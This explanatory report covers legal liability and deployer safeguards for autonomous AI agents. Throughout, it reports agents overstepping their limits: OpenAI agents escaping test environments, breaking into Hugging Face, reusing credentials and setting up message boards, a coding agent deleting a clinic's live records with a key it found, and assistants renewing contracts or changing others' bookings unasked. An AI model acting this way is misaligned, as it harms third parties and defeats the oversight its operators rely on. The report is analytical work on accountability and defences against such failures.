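A criminal case would be harder still, because the prosecution generally has to prove a guilty mind. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes how an agent given a lawful goal by a user could commit a crime to reach it, and might hire people through an online labour platform. If the agent had paid someone $20 to visit the tuner's house and restart her server, with a story about a repair, a visitor who believed the story would have lacked criminal intent, and so would the programmer. A court can ordinarily convict the person who deceived the visitor, but here the deception came from software. Krook is describing a risk rather than actual prosecutions. The gap in liability is smaller for offences that require only recklessness, since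 a company that ignores repeated break-ins by its agents could be found reckless.

### The suits against OpenAI

Hugging Face would be the natural plaintiff against OpenAI, since it could allege both negligence and violations of hacking laws. Its chief executive has no plans to sue, and Nvidia agreed to buy the company in September. An advocacy group and state governments have filed the existing suits.

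Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, was the first to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided that somebody had to sue, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, but the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is about ChatGPT and was filed weeks before the break-in. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in November.

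| | LASST | Florida | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | 29 September 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Subject | The Hugging Face break-in | Harm from ChatGPT, especially to children | Unsafe testing of models, including the break-in |
| Legal basis | Unfair competition law and the state hacking statute | Deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, public nuisance, misrepresentation | Unfair competition law and public nuisance |
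| Remedies sought | A court order | Orders, damages and up to $10,000 per violation | Orders, repayment of profits and $2,500 per violation from each defendant |

LASST's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems or causing its agents to do so, taking data and introducing a "computer contaminant", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. OpenAI says the break-in was serious and that it has acted in response, but calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

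LASST has to show that it can sue at all, because nobody hacked it, as far as it knows. It argues that it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the break-in, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. This argument could succeed, since California's Supreme Court accepted a similar one in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy. But AB 316 refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and OpenAI may well dispute that an agent harmed LASST if LASST's staff only spent time explaining a break-in at another organisation.

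The other problem is the word "knowingly". LASST argues that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards, according to *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026). What OpenAI's staff noticed in May and June partly supports this. But they didn't know that agents were inside Hugging Face in July, so a court would have to decide whether knowing about the earlier conduct is enough, and whether to combine what separate teams knew.

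Florida's original complaint against OpenAI would do little for someone like the tuner. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* describes ten counts about harms that include a teenager's suicide. But in September, Florida asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Dickinson Wright reports allegations that agents escaped their test environments and set up message boards. OpenAI replied that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards and wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

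California's case avoids some of the difficulty with intent. Unfair competition law covers unfair and misleading business practices as well as unlawful ones, so the state can rely on what OpenAI told the public. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

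IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the 80 incidents are losses of control that OpenAI reported itself, not confirmed attacks. The state's other claim, public nuisance, requires harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. A nuisance claim may suit a risk spread across the whole internet, but it requires judges to weigh the value of AI research, which they may be reluctant to do.

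Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI over a problem that "every major AI lab" has found. He also denied that the company had obstructed the investigation and said it had found no other incident as severe. If other companies have the same problem, that may show how hard it is to solve, but it also makes the harm easier to foresee, which weakens a defense against a negligence claim.

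The penalties may be small. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement or each misled customer. A court order could matter more. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could require better monitoring, and that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. That account may also matter more than the money to outsiders who want OpenAI to answer for the break-in, but Myrow adds that a settlement could prevent it.

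No court had ruled on the merits of any of these claims by mid-November 2026. In October, eight other states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others. In November, a group of nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. These suits could make agents safer for strangers in the future, but none would compensate the tuner for the server.

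### The EU's new rules on defective products

If the tuner lived in Belgium, she could have a better claim against the tool vendor. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software as a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside commercial activity. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still governs earlier products, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers software.

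The injured party would have to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the vendor was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, whether the product can keep learning after its release.

The directive also addresses the problem that the companies hold most of the evidence. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose what it has, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

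- The vendor fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke mandatory safety rules that were meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

If the technology is so complex that a defect or a causal link is still excessively difficult to prove, the injured party need only show that it is likely, and the court must then presume it. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions.

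An agent that erases a stranger's files while building a test environment looks like an obvious malfunction. The vendor might claim a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. This defence resembles Matthias's excuse but is harder to use, because it depends on what anyone could have found out, not just on what the vendor knew. After the break-ins of July 2026, few vendors could say this tendency was undiscoverable. The web designer's mistake probably wouldn't reduce what the vendor owed the stranger, and no contract can limit the vendor's liability to her.

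The directive's main limits are on who can claim and for what. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face, as a company, couldn't. The directive also excludes data used for professional purposes, so the tuner could recover something for her family photographs but nothing for the $30,000 in bookings. The patient who lost her surgery date couldn't claim for the clinic's records, but might be able to claim if the delay damaged her health.

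The directive mainly covers manufacturers, importers and some sellers. It does not cover a company that only uses an agent, unless that company substantially modifies the product. To claim for her lost bookings, or to sue the records company, the tuner would have to rely on Belgian fault law and prove carelessness and causation, much as she would in California. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, was meant for claims like this. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, a link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

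## What would the proposed liability rules change?

The piano tuner would have to prove either that someone was careless or that someone knowingly broke into her server, and she may not be able to. Lawmakers and scholars have suggested several ways to make such claims easier. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that the options under debate in Washington include the existing hacking law, the Federal Trade Commission's rules and a new federal statute.

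The White House sees little need for a new statute. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, think existing liability law would work better than new rules. But she quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who thinks it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm and whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give.

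### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced this bill on 1 October 2026. It covers only hacking and sets separate standards for "operators" and developers. An operator seems to be whoever runs the agent, usually the deployer.

An operator would be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if it knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. This would largely solve the tuner's problem of proving intentional access, since the records company knowingly ran its agent.

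It is less clear whose recklessness counts, the user's or the agent's. In law, recklessness usually means ignoring a known serious risk, and it's hard to say what an agent knows. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Hawley as writing that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". On that reading, the tuner would have to show that the records company knew its agent might break into other people's machines and ran it anyway. If courts looked at the agent's behaviour instead, the company could be liable for a deployment it had good reason to think was safe.

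Developers who knew, or had reason to know, that their agent could hack would be liable if they failed to set up reasonable safeguards against it. The developer of a leading model can hardly deny knowing this now, so most disputes would be about which safeguards are reasonable. OpenAI would have struggled to defend itself, because it had trained its models to hack and then ran them without the monitors it used elsewhere.

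Operators and developers could both face civil and criminal liability. Murphy wants the heads of AI companies to "face prison time" for the damage their products do. The existing hacking law allows up to five years in prison for a first offence of recklessly causing damage, if the loss reaches $5,000. The tuner's loss would meet that threshold if the bill keeps those sentences. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to block operators and developers that commit or attempt hacking offences.

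The patient in the records case would probably get nothing, because the agent deleted its own company's data with a key from the company's files, which isn't hacking. Many other failures don't involve hacking either. For example, ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) mentions an early OpenAI agent, Operator, that reportedly spent someone's money without permission.

Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the senators have introduced the bill. Dickinson Wright still described it as a proposal on 9 November. Its prospects look doubtful because Hawley disagrees with much of his own party about regulating AI, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), and President Trump has repeatedly rejected new rules.

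### The CLAIM Act and two broader bills

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the act would clarify when developers are liable for harm their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue the developers. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) describes it as draft legislation that Trahan had "floated", so it was at an earlier stage than the senators' bill.

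The focus on outsiders suits the tuner, who has no contract with anyone involved. Clarifying whom she can sue would help, but she would still have to show how the agent went wrong, and the companies have the logs she would need to do that.

Two other bills cover more kinds of harm. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025 to apply product liability law to AI. Developers would be liable for defective designs and missing warnings, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, and deployers could be liable in some circumstances, such as when they substantially modify a system. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn released a longer draft, the Trump America AI Act. Stone (2026), in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, explains that the draft would treat deployers as developers if they substantially modify a product or intentionally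 misuse it.

Neither description fits the records company very well. It used the agent roughly as sold, but with approvals switched off and a key that granted too much access stored in a file. These are typical ways for a deployer to cause harm, and a law based on product defects could easily fail to cover them. The patient would then have to prove ordinary negligence.

### When should a court treat an agent's act as intentional?

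The law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, address the intent problem without a new statute. They point out that courts infer intentions from conduct, since they can't observe them directly, and attribute intentions to corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay think the law can do the same with AI agents without treating them as legal persons.

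Mondaq lists the five factors they would have a court consider. Applied to the tuner's case, they look like this:

| Factor | What the court asks | In the tuner's case |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | How far did the agent go beyond its instructions? | Very far, since nobody had mentioned her server |
| Goal persistence | Did it keep pursuing its goal past obstacles? | Yes, it ran out of disk space and went looking for more |
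| Inducement of reliance | Did its makers design it to win trust or emotional engagement? | Irrelevant, as she never dealt with it |
| Opacity | Can anyone explain or reconstruct what it did? | Partly, from the logs |
| Deployment context | Was the setting high-risk, or were the users vulnerable? | Probably not, since the task was to build a test environment |

The factors have no weights, so two judges using this table could disagree. It's also unclear whether opacity should count for or against a finding of intent. If missing records made that finding less likely, a company would gain by keeping poor logs. Mondaq stresses that the factors aren't yet part of any recognised legal test.

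They also leave open whose intention it is. Gervais and Nay write that "The AI is the means of attribution, not its target", and the possible targets include developers, deployers, integrators (firms that build a model into other software) and users. In the tuner's case, the two factors that point most clearly to intent are about the agent's behaviour, so they don't help a court choose between the company that trained the agent and the company that deployed it.

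### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center think the law should first ask how dangerous a system is and whether anyone can be held accountable for it. They borrow their categories from medieval English animal law. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes four:

| | Someone is accountable | Nobody clearly is |
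|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot for small businesses. The owner corrects mistakes and compensates people. | Fox: an open model that thousands of people have copied and changed. The law mostly tolerates it, unless its creator was malicious or extremely careless. |
| High risk | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients. The owner is liable and faces closer regulation. | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents. Regulators keep them away from anything dangerous. |

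Weinstock also proposes digital "dog tags", standard data that identify an agent's owner, permissions and authority. The tuner could use a tag to find out whose agent had deleted her files. This works only if the agent carries a tag and her server records it, and a deployer that wants to avoid lawsuits has a reason to leave it off. For agents that nobody can trace to a person, Weinstock suggests insurance pools, compensation funds or a legal status similar to a corporation's.

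The article treats the Hugging Face break-in as a version of the wolf scenario, the category where regulators have the most trouble holding anyone accountable. That seems wrong. The agents were out of control for a while, but they belonged to OpenAI, which admitted this within days of connecting them to the break-in. They were closer to pit bulls whose owner had left the gate open. If losing control of an agent were enough to make it a wolf, the companies with the worst failures of supervision would be the hardest to hold accountable.

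An agent's category also depends on its access. A coding agent limited to one test volume is low-risk, but the same agent with a key to forty clinics' records is not. Someone therefore has to classify each deployment, and usually only the deployer has enough information to do it.

### Liability without carelessness

The old common law made keepers of wild animals pay for any harm the animals did, however careful the keepers had been. This is called strict liability, and American courts also apply it to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting. The proposed rules would extend it well beyond defective products, which existing law already covers. A company would have to pay for a clinic's lost data even if it had taken every reasonable precaution, so the injured party could be compensated in the narrow set of cases where nobody is to blame.

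Strict liability would also affect how many agents a company runs, because the company would have to pay even for accidents that care can't prevent. Under negligence law, a careful company pays nothing for those accidents, so it has no legal reason to run fewer agents.

The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if judges consider AI socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged Congress to impose it on developers at the Senate hearing on 30 September.

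The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks from AI, has written a model bill for states. It compares developing the most advanced models to blasting or storing explosives, and argues that victims can't prove carelessness inside a company they can't see into. Strict liability would remove the need to prove carelessness, though the tuner would still have to prove that the agent caused her loss.

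She couldn't use the bill, though, because it covers only catastrophes. The thresholds in the Future of Life Institute's text include substantial injury or illness to 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, and property damage above $1 billion in twelve months. Losses over the year seem to be counted together, but it would take more than 33,000 the size of hers to reach a billion dollars. LawAI, which works on law and AI policy, also recommends strict liability only for certain extreme harms: attacks on critical infrastructure, and harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would apply the rule to developers and some deployers. Of the 2025 and 2026 incidents, PocketOS would fall far short of harms this extreme, and Hugging Face probably would too.

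### Why liability may not move a small firm

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance each year of causing a $100 million loss, and a $2 million precaution would cut that chance to 1%. The expected annual loss would fall from $5 million to $1 million. A company that expected to pay for all the harm would take the precaution, because it would save $4 million a year for $2 million.

A company with only $20 million in assets can't lose more than $20 million, whatever a court awards. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". The precaution reduces its expected loss from $1 million to $0.2 million, so it would be spending $2 million to save $0.8 million. It would need at least $50 million at stake for the precaution to pay for itself. Neither strict liability nor higher damages would change this, because the company would already lose everything it has.

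A company that could pay the full $100 million can have the same weak incentive if injured parties seldom win. If they identify the right company and prove their claim only 40% of the time, the company saves an expected $1.6 million, which is again too little. So rules about evidence, or tags that identify an agent's owner, may matter as much as the legal standard.

The best argument for criminal penalties is probably that a manager can't escape prison by letting the company go bankrupt. Another option is to make the company buy insurance for losses it couldn't pay itself.

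### Compulsory insurance

In the example, an insurer that covers the whole loss would have to charge at least $5 million a year without the precaution, but could charge $1 million with it. A company would save $4 million in premiums by spending $2 million on the precaution, so even a small firm has a reason to take it. This works only if the insurer can check that the precaution is in place. If it charges everyone the same, a company can't lower its premium by taking more care.

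Keith reports that panellists in Washington discussed a liability scheme based on the Price-Anderson Act, which has governed nuclear accidents in the United States since 1957. Each operator of a large reactor must carry private insurance, now about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared pool, which raises the total to roughly $16 billion. Operators are not liable beyond that amount, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

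Sharing losses gives operators a reason to watch one another, but reactors are a much easier case than AI agents. The United States has fewer than a hundred reactors, the government licenses and inspects each one, and everyone knows who runs it. A coding agent can run in thousands of companies, with settings no insurer has seen and a model that may change next month.

The panel's experts also noted that different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. If 1,000 deployers each have a 1% yearly chance of a $100 million loss, and the failures are independent, an insurer can expect about ten losses a year and will rarely see more than twenty. If the failures all depend on one flaw in one model, each year has a 99% chance of no losses and a 1% chance of 1,000 at once, which would cost $100 billion. The average yearly cost is $1 billion in both cases, but few insurers could survive a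 $100 billion loss. A cap like the one in Price-Anderson makes the risk insurable, but the industry pays nothing for harm above the cap, just as a small firm pays nothing for harm beyond its assets.

In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Many of those policies already excluded lost electronic data, so the tuner's bookings might not have been covered anyway. Some insurers do sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than expected. That cover may not help with a rare break-in, since the tool could still be working as well as it did when the policy began.

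### Objections to the proposals

Keith reports that the panellists warned against assuming that a developer has criminal intent because its agent broke the law. This objection probably doesn't defeat the senators' standard for operators, if the operators themselves must have been reckless. The standard for developers is harder to defend, because a company that "had reason to know" what its agent could do may only have been careless, and criminal law seldom imprisons people for carelessness. Hawley described the criminal part more narrowly, as charging companies that "know" their agents are capable of crimes.

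A law that punishes developers only when they had actual knowledge of a risk gives them a reason to test less. One fair compromise would be to require actual knowledge for prison sentences but only "reason to know" for damages. Prosecutors would also have to make sure they charge the people who made the decisions, since the name in the logs may belong to someone who was only on duty that weekend.

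Another objection is that a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download can't see who runs it, repair old copies or cut off access. Another model bill, from the Future of Life Institute, would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless a third party alters the model "substantially and unforeseeably". That exception may not help the developer of an open model, because anyone can foresee that somebody will remove the safeguards. But the developer chooses whether to publish, and can first test what the model does without its safeguards. LawAI adds that victims may go unpaid if they can sue only a small, hostile group with little money.

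The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* cites the economist Tyler Cowen's view that AI providers would probably go bankrupt if they were fully liable for everything their systems produce. The article adds that plaintiffs would sue the provider because it can pay, even when the user was at fault. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that Hawley's earlier bills would set back American AI and the economy. Liability does have costs, and compulsory insurance would burden small firms most. In the example above, the small firm's yearly cost rises from an expected $1 million to at least $3 million, including the precaution. If the agent doesn't earn that much, the firm will have to stop using it. But without insurance, most of that cost falls on strangers who never agreed to bear it.

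Tougher liability could also make companies disclose less about their failures. OpenAI published a detailed account of the Hugging Face break-in, and anyone suing over the attack can use the company's admissions as evidence. Other firms may therefore publish less detail about their own incidents. At the Senate hearing, Krishnan reports, Chris Painter of METR asked for more public information about incidents. A company that fears a lawsuit has good reason to refuse.

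One response is to make disclosure compulsory. The administration's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers on 9 October that they must report incidents immediately, but it didn't specify what would happen to those that don't. PYMNTS describes a bill that would give companies seven days to notify the Department of Commerce of certain dangerous incidents, such as a model evading human oversight. Congress could also copy its rule for air crashes, which bars plaintiffs from using the federal safety board's reports as evidence in a suit for damages but lets them prove the underlying facts. That would encourage companies to be frank with investigators, though reporting to Commerce wouldn't by itself inform the tuner.

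### Which duties fall on someone who can carry them out?

| Proposal | Who bears the duty | Can they act on it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers for safeguards, operators for how they run the agent | Mostly yes |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Yes for the model's behaviour, no for a customer's keys |
| AI LEAD Act | Mainly developers | Yes for design and warnings, but it may miss a careless deployer |
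| Five factors | Whoever the court chooses | Depends on the court |
| Animal-law scheme | The owner | Yes, until nobody can trace the owner |
| Strict liability for catastrophes | Developers, and some deployers in LawAI's version | Partly, since others control the access |
| Compulsory insurance | Whoever must buy it | Yes, if insurers can check and reward precautions |

The senators' bill fits best, because each side's duty concerns something it controls. A developer can train and test a model so that it doesn't use passwords it finds, and a deployer can stop its agent from logging into outside machines. The bill's weakness is that it applies only to hacking.

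Holding only developers liable would still make sense for dangers that come from the model itself, especially when thousands of deployers share the same flaw and none of them can fix it. It makes less sense when the danger comes from an access key with too many permissions, which the developer can't see. A developer held liable for such keys might limit what every customer can do, including careful ones.

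Contracts could undo any of these rules by making a small deployer pay for a mistake that only its supplier could have prevented. If a developer could prevent a loss for $2 million but its terms pass the whole loss to a customer with $20 million, the developer saves nothing by preventing it, and the customer can't retrain the model. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* therefore has a separate title on "unconscionable liability limitations", and Blackburn's draft would make unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable. The Future of Life Institute would void business contracts that shift a leading developer's liability to others.

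## What should a deployer settle before an agent gets access?

A deployer usually can't retrain the model or rewrite its supplier's terms, but it decides which credentials an agent gets and what those credentials give access to. In the records case, several of the company's employees could have prevented the deletion before the programmer typed her request. They would have needed to know what the agent could reach, and one of them would have needed the authority to refuse that access.

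### An owner who can say no

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants organisations to decide before deployment who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. In the text that New Business reprints, the NCSC adds that these people should be "empowered and incentivised to intervene if necessary".

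Naming an owner mainly closes the active responsibility gap, in which nobody treats a danger as their own problem. At the records company, one team issued the key and a manager switched off approvals, and neither had to ask the other. An owner who had to agree to both decisions might have noticed that together they let an agent delete live records unchecked.

A deployer can quickly check whether the person responsible for an agent has real authority by asking what she could do on a Sunday. She should be able to pause the agent, revoke its keys and keep it off on Monday when people complain, without anyone's permission. She also needs a deputy with the same powers. This arrangement takes a few hours a week of a fairly senior person's time, and some work may go undone while the agent is off.

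A company that names an owner for an agent without giving them the powers the role requires has set up a "moral crumple zone" in advance, a person who will take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. ICAEW's *Setting up an AI agent correctly part 2 six safeguards*, advice from an accountancy body, would make a named person responsible for an agent's access and safeguards, and for "all actions taken by the agent and the outcomes". That person can reasonably be answerable for all of this, but blaming them for all of it would be unfair, since they can't control how the model behaves.

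TechFinitive's *AI agents can make changes. They cannot own the consequences*, an opinion piece by the founder of a software platform, separates four roles that companies tend to treat as one: the actor that made the change, the person who delegated the authority, the mechanism that allowed the action, and the owner who accepted the risk. In the records case, the agent was the actor, a team had delegated far more authority than it meant to by leaving a key in a file, and nobody had accepted the risk.

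### A list of what the agent holds

OpenAI's corporate guide recommends an inventory of all agents, including pilots, that records each one's owner, purpose, reachable systems and possible actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies add that a company should regularly compare its inventory with the agents that are actually running, and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't listed. If someone forgets to list one, the job that depends on it won't run, and the resulting complaint will reveal the omission.

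Each agent on the list should have its own account. If it borrows a person's key, the log will record that she changed the live system, even if she was at lunch. TechFinitive proposes that an agent's authority *A* should be the overlap of three sets of permissions:

*A* = *D* ∩ *U* ∩ *P*

An agent can take an action only if the user has delegated it, the user may currently take it, and company policy allows it in that situation. If a programmer may read live appointments but delegates only work on test volumes, the agent can't read the appointments. If she loses a permission, the agent loses it too.

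The list takes perhaps an afternoon to make for one agent, but keeping it accurate for hundreds requires someone assigned to the work. It closes part of the knowledge gap, because at least one person can look up what access an agent is supposed to have. But it records only what people believe their keys are for, and PocketOS would have listed its token under "domains". The formula has a similar weakness, because it covers the agent's own account but not someone else's key that the agent finds while working.

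### Testing the reach

The company can find such keys by looking for them from where the agent will stand:

1. Log in with the agent's account, on the machine where it will run.
2. Search every readable file for passwords and keys.
3. Find out what each one opens, without changing anything.
4. Repeat the search from every system that opens, until nothing new turns up.
5. Try to load a web page outside the company's network.

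In the earlier example with one token, the search would have led through the reminder service to the old key that can delete live records. That key accounted for most of the expected loss. The search might take an engineer two days.

Trial runs will probably miss a rare break-in, so they can't replace checking for the connection, which is there every time. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also recommends testing whether agents that work in groups can reuse credentials and communicate across sessions, as OpenAI's agents did.

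The test result goes out of date as soon as somebody adds a key, so the company has to repeat the test after every significant change. It can't safely try a deletion on the live system, so it has to use a copy or trust the provider's documentation. It also can't probe other companies' systems without permission, since that might break hacking laws. OpenAI suggests asking suppliers for their threat models (analyses of what could go wrong) and past security audits, though a small customer may not get them.

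A company that runs the test and doesn't fix the flaw it finds has created written proof that it knew. Skipping the test to avoid that record, as a cautious lawyer might prefer, would still be a mistake, because an injured party could easily point to a two-day search as a precaution the company failed to take.

### Narrow keys that expire

Least privilege means that a program gets only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. Limiting what the program can access protects against different accidents than limiting how long it has access.

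A key with narrow permissions limits what the agent can do while it is working. Expiry adds little protection during that time, since an agent that needs eleven seconds can do all its damage with a key that lasts an hour. But expiry would have helped in the records case, where the agent found a key that someone had left in a file. If that key had expired an hour after its last legitimate use, the agent could not have used it. So the company has to shorten the life of everyone's keys, not only the agent's.

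The reminder service needs a working key at all times to look up appointments, so expiry wouldn't help there. That key should only be able to read appointments. The agent could then still leak data through it, but couldn't delete the volume.

OpenAI describes a system that gives each task a token, which the agent exchanges for short-lived credentials, one for each resource and action. It recommends keeping those credentials out of the text the model reads. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would also bar agents from changing their own privileges. These controls take engineering time, and programs break when credentials expire at the wrong moment. If new credentials are slow to get, people will go back to sharing old ones. Sometimes the supplier doesn't offer narrow enough credentials, as PocketOS found.

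An agent can exceed its task even when its permissions are perfect. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices. It notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and renews it so that the invoices can keep moving. The vendor is on the approved list and the amount is within the limit, but nobody asked the agent to commit the company to a contract. Checking whether a payment belongs to the task is harder for a payment system than checking the amount, so some actions need a separate decision.

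### Copies and undo

A backup makes it matter less who knew what, though it doesn't clarify that question. On the earlier figures, a copy that none of the company's connected systems can reach is worth up to $9,800 a year to the company, and it works whether or not anyone finds the old key. If a small firm can afford only one of these practices, it should probably start with this kind of backup.

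The backup copy also has to be out of reach of the staff's everyday accounts, since an agent may use one. Someone has to practise restoring it, because otherwise the firm may discover during an outage that the copy is months old. A delay before deletions take effect, like the one Railway added for deletions requested by programs, costs even less.

Neither measure recovers an appointment that a clinic entered after the last copy, and a backup can't undo a leak once someone has read the data. The damage may also be in a system that the deployer doesn't own. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an AI assistant in Australia altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't put them back.

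In a notice about the case, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and warned against giving them broad access. The warning about access is more useful, because the risk depended on what the agent could change. Booking a gym class seems to be a low-risk task, but this agent could also change other people's bookings.

### Limits that hold without anyone watching

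An operator who is asleep can still rely on a limit if the system enforces it. Suppose *n* agents each take *r* harmful actions a minute, each action does at most *d* of damage, and someone stops them after *t* minutes. The total damage is then at most

*n* × *r* × *t* × *d*

If ten agents each delete six patient files a minute, they will have deleted 1,800 by the time someone steps in half an hour later. Limiting each agent to one deletion a minute reduces the total to 300, but every additional agent can add up to 30 more. A single limit of ten deletions an hour, shared by all agents, allows at most ten in that half-hour, however many are running. Likewise, a limit of $500 per payment is little use without a limit on the day's total.

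A rate limit wouldn't have helped in the original records case, because the agent needed only one call to delete everything. The company had to reduce *d* instead, for example by having the storage service block requests to delete a whole volume at once.

These limits partly close the control gap that machine speed creates, because they stop an agent that no person could stop in time. They also block some legitimate work. An agent with a good reason to delete 500 test files will get stuck, and someone has to decide whether to raise the limit. The limits fail if the agent can get a second account with its own allowance, or if nothing enforces them, as with Knight Capital's $2 million limit. OpenAI adds that advisory checks, such as a model that reviews another model's plans, should never be the only protection against actions that must not happen automatically.

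### Reading 20 changes out of 400

The records company's agents make 400 changes a day, and one reviewer can properly check 32. If 20 of the changes are irreversible, she needs five hours to review those at 15 minutes each, which fits in her day. The company then has to sort the changes correctly. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and having designers or operators, never the agent, decide which ones need approval. For the records company, that might look like this:

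| Kind of action | Example | What happens first |
|---|---|---|
| Small and reversible | Rebuilding a test volume | Automatic limits apply |
| Widespread but reversible | Changing the appointment screen | Automated tests, then a trial at one clinic |
| Irreversible | Removing a column from the live records | A person reviews it for 15 minutes |
| Forbidden | Deleting a backup | The agent has no key that can do it |

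The agencies also suggest having several agents approve moderate-risk actions. That may catch random errors, but agents that run on the same model could easily make the same mistake.

If the agents' output doubles and the share of irreversible changes stays the same, reviewing those changes will take ten hours a day. If the sorting rule misses one irreversible change in twenty, one will go unread every day, or about 250 in a working year. Changes that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. For example, one might remove a confirmation step from the deletion tool while another schedules the tool to run every night. OpenAI recommends testing combinations of an agent's tools for this reason, though nobody can test them all.

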